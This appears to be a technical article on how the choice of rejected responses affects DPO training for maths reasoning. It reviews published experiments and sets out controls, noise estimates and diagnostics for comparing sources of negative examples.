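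Training on wrong answers alone goes back at least to Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*. They had GPT-4o score incorrect answers and trained Llama-3-8B to prefer the less wrong one, keeping only pairs with the widest score gaps:

| Training on the model's own answers | Shortest path in a network | Knowledge puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 55.5 |
| Wrong over wrong, widest half of gaps | 20.3 | 59.7 |
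| Wrong over wrong, widest tenth of gaps | 29.2 | 58.4 |
| Wrong over wrong, ordered using the known answer | 18.2 | 57.6 |
| Right over wrong | 15.3 | 80.5 |

Using the widest gaps clearly helped on the network problems but not on the puzzles, where right answers mattered far more. Each test had only about 60 questions. A wide gap also makes the labels more reliable. GPT-4o ordered two wrong answers correctly 64% of the time in the widest half of pairs and 71% in the widest tenth. An answer key removes this advantage, so results from chat, which has no key, may exaggerate how much a wide gap helps in maths. But label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because ordering the answers with the known solution did worse on the network problems than using GPT-4o's widest gaps.

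### Keeping the chosen response fixed

Experiments on chat data conflict on how large the quality gap should be. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of score difference. DPO did worse as the difference shrank, though the closest pairs were still useful for SFT on their chosen responses. *AIR* (2025) found that a moderate score difference of two or three worked best, beating small differences by an average of 1.3 points and large ones by 5.4. Sorting existing pairs by their gap can change how good the chosen responses are, so these results don't isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

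Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They start from the formula that helps explain Geng's results, in which DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by $(q_c/q_r)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $q_r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the best policy is exactly $q_c$, the distribution of chosen responses. But developers usually set $\beta$ near 0.1, and the best policy can then be better than $q_c$. Suppose the reference model solves the baker's problem 50% of the time and the model that wrote the chosen responses solves it 60% of the time. The best policy is right 60% of the time with $\beta=1$, but 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Real training stops well short of that, but Geng's students did surpass the models that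 wrote their chosen responses.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Pan, Cai and colleagues gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, ranked by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. Each score is the average of three runs:

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
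| Best over low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Chat scores varied over a range of 10.7 points when the chosen response changed and 2.9 points when the rejected response changed. On GSM8K, both ranges were 1.8 points. The sampling error on a test of that size is about 1.1 points, so the maths results provide little evidence about which response matters more.

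Another comparison kept the chosen responses the same and varied only the reward gap between them and the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the chat score by 1.4, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score by 0.8. GSM8K scores fell by 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. This is the cleanest available test of how the rejected response's judged quality affects training, and the effect was small for chat and absent for maths. However, most prompts were general requests, so few of the rejected responses were failed maths solutions.

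Pan, Cai and colleagues also show that rejected responses can contribute almost nothing when the current policy writes them and nobody checks them. Early in training, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the average push from the rejected side is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The remaining objective is roughly SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In tests on GSM8K, this version of DPO scored within 0.2 points of plain SFT.

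If an outcome checker discards every correct sample, the same average instead becomes $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{wrong}\mid x)$, the gradient of the log-probability of failing. DPO then lowers the model's total chance of writing a wrong solution. Unchecked samples from the policy and rejection-sampled negatives may be equally close to the chosen response by most measures, but only the negatives, which have been checked, carry information about what to avoid.

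### Likelihood and maths

Few studies sort pairs by likelihood and then test the model on maths. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, had a model answer questions with and without a hint, and used the hinted answer as the chosen response. For each pair, they measured how much the hint lowered the average log-probability of the tokens in the unhinted answer. A small drop suggests that the model considers the two answers similar. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different parts of this ranking:

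| Pairs kept | Average on AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 8.8 |
| Half with the smallest drop | 11.8 |
| Middle 60% | 12.5 |
| Half with the largest drop | 10.4 |
| All | 10.6 |

The closer half of the pairs beat the more distant half by 1.4 points, and the middle of the range did slightly better still. Huang, Liu and colleagues call the differences modest. They suspect that large drops occur when a hint reveals the answer. If so, the distant pairs also have less instructive chosen responses. Fewer than a tenth of the training pairs were maths problems.

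### Whether the findings conflict

| Experiment | What it mainly changed | Chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hamdan and Yuret | Whether the wrong answer fits the question | Same |
| Rao and colleagues | Overlap of text | Partly rewritten |
| Lee and colleagues, choice of writer | Judged quality | Improved |
| Pan, Cai and colleagues, best response fixed | Judged quality | Same |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues | Shift in likelihood | Different selection |

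The cases for near misses and for a large gap conflict less than they seem to. Hamdan and Yuret compared wrong options from the same question with irrelevant text. Nobody who favours a large gap proposes using irrelevant text as the rejected response, and a weak model's attempt at the baker's problem is at least relevant, so it would count as a near miss by Hamdan and Yuret's standard. Lee and colleagues did not vary how close the rejected response was to a fixed correct solution, so their results don't count against near misses.

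Results in maths are in tension over how close the two responses should be in judged quality. In MathVerifier, moderately wrong solutions worked better as rejected responses than random failures, and in Di, convincing solutions worked better than sampled ones. In Lee, however, the pairs with the widest quality gaps did about as well as the full dataset. None of these results isolates the effect of the rejected response's quality, because MathVerifier also removed garbled traces, Di's comparison included some suspiciously bad runs, and Lee had no random subset for comparison.

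Overlap in wording between the two responses is separate from the gap in their quality. The theory of displacement predicts trouble when the responses share a long ending, even if a judge considers the chosen one far better, as when the rejected response copies it except for one absurd number. A rejected response that is almost as good as the chosen one needn't cause displacement if its wording is different.

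### An experiment that would separate the distances

The chosen response has to stay the same while the rejected one changes along one distance at a time:

1. Fix one correct solution to each problem and use it in every run.
2. Collect many wrong solutions to the same problems from the student, from edits of the correct solution, and from weaker and unrelated models.
3. Score each wrong solution on all three distances. The judge should have played no part in producing the solutions. Overlap should count only text after the first difference, because identical openings cancel. Likelihood should come from the reference model.
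4. For each problem, pick rejected responses that are high or low on each distance, which gives eight groups. Match their lengths as closely as possible.
5. Train on each group with the same number of pairs and several random seeds, tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each.

If the model learns more from fine distinctions in quality than from a clear contrast, the groups with close quality should give better results at every level of overlap and likelihood; otherwise, they should give worse results. If displacement occurs, the probability of the correct solution should fall in the high-overlap groups. Squeezing should do the most damage in the groups where overlap and likelihood are both low.

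Some groups will be hard to fill, since a judge will rarely see a solution as terrible if it copies most of the correct text and is also likely under the model. A smaller version of the experiment could compare two rejected responses to the same problem that match on two distances and differ on the third. At accuracies near 80%, either version would need roughly 13,000 test problems to distinguish a one-point difference from chance, about ten times as many as GSM8K's test set contains, if the two models' errors are independent.

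## Testing which source works for a given model

Published comparisons are a poor guide to which rejected responses will suit a particular model, partly because results can reverse with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with SFT on several sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on GSM8K problems. DPO scored 5.3 points lower than SFT with 1.5 billion parameters but 7.4 points higher with 7 billion. Developers therefore have to test the sources on their own model, changing only the rejected responses.

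### The comparison

An arm is one version of the training. A seed sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the data.

1. Start every arm from the same checkpoint. Set aside validation problems for tuning and test problems for the final scores.
2. Find one correct solution to each training problem and use it as the chosen response in every arm.
3. Get a rejected response to each problem from every source. Drop any problem for which a source has none.
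4. Pick rejected responses of similar length, so that every arm trains on the same number of pairs and about the same number of tokens.
5. Try the same values of $\beta$ and the learning rate in every arm, and keep the best setting by validation accuracy.
6. Retrain each arm at its best setting with at least five new seeds, then run the test.

Models rarely fail on easy problems, so the third step leaves mostly problems of medium difficulty. The comparison then shows which source gives better pairs, but not which gives the most for the money. If one source yields far more pairs, as written errors did in Kim, Yang and colleagues' audio experiment, it's worth running a second comparison that spends the same amount on each source and drops no problems.

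A longer rejected response can widen the margin with a smaller change to each token, so developers should match the lengths of chosen and rejected responses by selecting from several candidates. Cutting long responses short would mostly teach the model to avoid incomplete ones.

Using the same $\beta$ for every source can favor one of them, because the best value depends on the pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, took chosen responses from a dialogue dataset and paired them either with the original rejected responses or with more distant ones from a small SFT model. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 with the original pairs lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%, but raising $\beta$ helped with the distant pairs. If the best value is at the edge of the tested range, the developer should widen the range. Hiss and colleagues got their best result from noisy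 self-judged pairs with $\beta=5$, the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

The final runs need new seeds because the best score in a search is partly due to chance. If nine settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the nine will score about 3 points above their average.

Comparing four sources and an SFT control takes 70 training runs, with nine settings and five final seeds for each. This is affordable for small models with short answers, but long reasoning traces would cost far more. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours of GPU time and cost around \$705.

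### What the controls rule out

Comparing each arm with the untrained checkpoint shows whether that arm improved the model at all. The developer should score the checkpoint on the same hardware and with the same program as the trained models, because a published score may come from a different set-up. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested Open-RS, a family of models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other maths tests. Under identical conditions, the Open-RS models were not significantly better than the model they started from.

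Comparing DPO with SFT on the chosen responses shows whether the rejected responses contributed anything. Without this control, a developer can credit the rejected responses with gains that came from more training on correct solutions. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO behaves roughly like SFT when the rejected responses come from the policy and nobody checks them. Di and colleagues didn't include this control, so their results don't show how much the models would have gained from the chosen responses alone. The SFT run needs as much hyperparameter tuning as the DPO runs.

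An optional control is to pair each chosen response with a wrong solution to a different problem. If training on these pairs works as well as training on the real ones, the particular errors don't matter. Pei and colleagues found that random Wikipedia passages did about as well as tailored descriptions of bad habits, which suggests that this can happen.

### Auditing the pairs

Before training, someone should read roughly 200 random pairs from each source without knowing the source or which response was chosen. For each response, the reader records whether the answer is right, the reasoning is sound and the text is complete. Di and colleagues' list of error types includes two that aren't the model's fault: a wrong answer in the key, and a checker that misreads a correct answer. Either can put a correct solution in the rejected slot.

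If 10 of 200 sampled rejected responses are correct, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Finding none suggests a rate below about 1.5%. Extra pairs from easy problems are worth reading because an outcome checker's false rejections make up a larger share of the rejected responses there.

If one source has more wrong labels than another, the comparison will partly measure label accuracy. The developer should clean every source by the same rule. If a problem's pair from one source fails that rule, the problem should be removed from every source's training set.

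### The noise in an AIME score

In Di and colleagues' results, DPO with plausible negatives raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 11.00% to 14.67%. They sampled ten answers to each of 30 problems, so the model went from 33 right answers out of 300 to 44. If the answers are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of being right, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{300}}$$

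The standard error is 1.8 points for the lower score and 2.0 for the higher one, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.8^2+2.0^2}\approx 2.7$ points. The gain of 3.7 points is only about 1.4 times as large, so chance could easily produce it.

The 2.7 figure is an upper limit on the sampling noise because problems differ in difficulty, and those the model always or never solves add no noise. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through AIME 2024 ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while the formula for a single pass gives 6.0. If Di's two models vary as little, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and sampling alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

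The gain might still not hold for other problems. To estimate this, take the difference between the two models' scores on each problem and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of these 30 differences. The standard error is then $s_d/\sqrt{30}$, which covers both the sampling of answers and the choice of problems. The same 11 extra right answers can lead to very different conclusions:

| Where the 11 extra right answers fall | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
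|---|---|---|
| Six on one problem and five on another | 2.6 points | 1.4 |
| One on each of eleven problems | 0.9 points | 4.1 |

The averages in the paper don't show which case is closer to the truth. This gain was also the largest of the study's six AIME gains, and the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the real effect.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends this problem-by-problem comparison. For two typical models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, comparing by problem and averaging over many answers cut the standard error of the difference from 6 points to between 1 and 2. Adding a term for training runs to Wang's formula gives

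$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\mathrm{problems}}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{answers}}}{KR}\right)+\frac{2\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}^2}{R}$$

$N$ is the number of problems, $K$ the number of answers to each and $R$ the number of training runs per arm. $V_{\mathrm{problems}}$ is the variance of the true difference across problems, $V_{\mathrm{answers}}$ is the variance from sampling answers, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the $V_{\mathrm{answers}}$ term. Once $K$ reaches about ten, a developer usually gains more from adding problems, such as by combining several years of AIME, or from adding training runs.

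### Variation between runs and set-ups

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe that differed only in their seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain much of its lower score.

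Li's DPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter model, though the larger figure comes from only two runs. Ignoring all other noise, a developer who wants a one-point difference between sources to be twice its standard error would need 3 runs per source with the smaller model and more than 30 with the larger one.

Changing the seed must also change the order of the training data. Li's first DPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, because the training program never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. After Li fixed this, the average was 49.08%. Comparing the first few batches of two runs with different seeds is enough to catch the bug.

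Evaluation also adds variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points even after averaging over seeds. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. All the models being compared should therefore be evaluated with the same program on the same type of machine. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that AIME 2025 results can differ even between two sets of five runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

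Testing more sources also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Four sources make six pairwise comparisons, so the developer should name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance threshold. Li used a stricter threshold to test 19 alternatives to the DPO loss and found none significantly better than ordinary DPO, although the best scored 4.1 points higher on average over five seeds. A strict threshold with few seeds can miss a real gain, so such a result is better treated as inconclusive than as evidence that the two methods perform equally.

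### What to log

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses should come from held-out pairs as well as training pairs. Changes from the starting checkpoint usually mean the following:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Training is working as intended |
| Falls | Falls further | Likelihood displacement |
| Rises | Rises less | The model is learning what the two share, such as their style |
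| Barely changes | Falls very far | The rejected response dominates the training |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | The labels are close to random, or the updates are too small |

The developer can check whether displacement is harmful by tracking the probability of a second correct solution to each problem, one that isn't in any preference pair. If its probability rises while the chosen response's falls, training has likely shifted probability to other correct wordings. If both fall, reading a few dozen new outputs should show where the probability went.

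A growing margin between chosen and rejected responses is weak evidence of progress, since Hiss and colleagues saw the margin keep growing after accuracy had stalled. If the margin grows on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, the model is memorising.

The developer should record response length and the share of responses that reach the token limit. Longer answers aren't necessarily better reasoned. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well before the limit. The developer should also score answers both with and without requiring an exact format. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with the requirement and 62.9% without it, so an arm of the test could appear to win only because it taught the model the format.

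Pass@1 and pass@$k$ (at least one success in $k$ attempts) measure different kinds of improvement. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, RL raised DeepScaleR's pass@1 by 9.0 points but its pass@10 by only 0.2, so the model mainly became more reliable. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised another model's pass@1 by 5.7 points and its pass@10 by 13.5, so that model solved problems it had previously missed. If pass@1 rises while pass@$k$ falls, the model's responses are becoming less varied.

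Pass@$k$ is noisy when the developer samples only $k$ answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives pass@8 scores of 46.7%, 33.3% and 50.0% for the same untrained model on the same 30 competition problems, with three evaluation seeds. A steadier estimate takes $n$ answers to a problem, of which $c$ are right, and computes

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

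With 8 answers, each problem counts as 0 or 1 towards pass@8. With 16 answers, 2 of them right, it counts as 0.77.

An evaluation should report the number of errors of each type as well as their shares. Suppose a model makes 40 arithmetic slips and 30 misreadings before training, and 10 slips and 30 misreadings afterwards. The share of misreadings rises from 43% to 75%, although their number hasn't changed. Whoever labels the errors shouldn't know which arm of the experiment produced them.

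Tests outside maths should cover behaviour as well as knowledge. Every method Li tried left the 1.5-billion-parameter model within 0.3 points of its starting average on three general benchmarks, while GSM8K scores varied by 19 points. General benchmarks can miss changes in how well a model follows instructions, admits its own errors or defends a correct answer when a user objects, so each needs a separate test.

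### Matching symptoms to changes

Each symptom below can have other causes, such as too high a learning rate, so the developer should change one thing at a time and repeat each run with several seeds.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the rejected responses | Next change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen response and other correct solutions all become less likely | They share too much text with the chosen responses after the error | End both responses at the faulty step, or use separately written failures |
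| The rejected response's probability collapses and outputs become repetitive | The model would almost never write them | Sample fresh failures from the current model |
| The margin grows but validation accuracy stalls | They share a feature that gives them away | Train a small classifier to find the feature, then remove it |
| The margin barely grows at any setting | Many are as good as the chosen responses | Audit more pairs, and let an answer key decide what is wrong |
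| DPO only matches SFT on the chosen responses | They contain few errors that the model makes | Choose failures that match the model's most common errors |
| Accuracy falls below the untrained model's at every setting | Some are correct solutions | Recheck every answer and discard disputed ones |
| Pass@1 rises but pass@$k$ falls | They include sound methods spoiled by one late slip | Train on the faulty step alone |
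| One type of error stays as common as before | None contains that error | Add sampled failures of that type |
| Responses grow longer without becoming more accurate | They are much shorter than the chosen responses | Match the lengths within each pair |
| More answers lack a readable final answer | Their format differs from that of the chosen responses | Put both responses in the same format |
| The model drops correct answers when users object | Their writer gives in less often than the writer of the chosen responses | Use two writers that give in about equally often |
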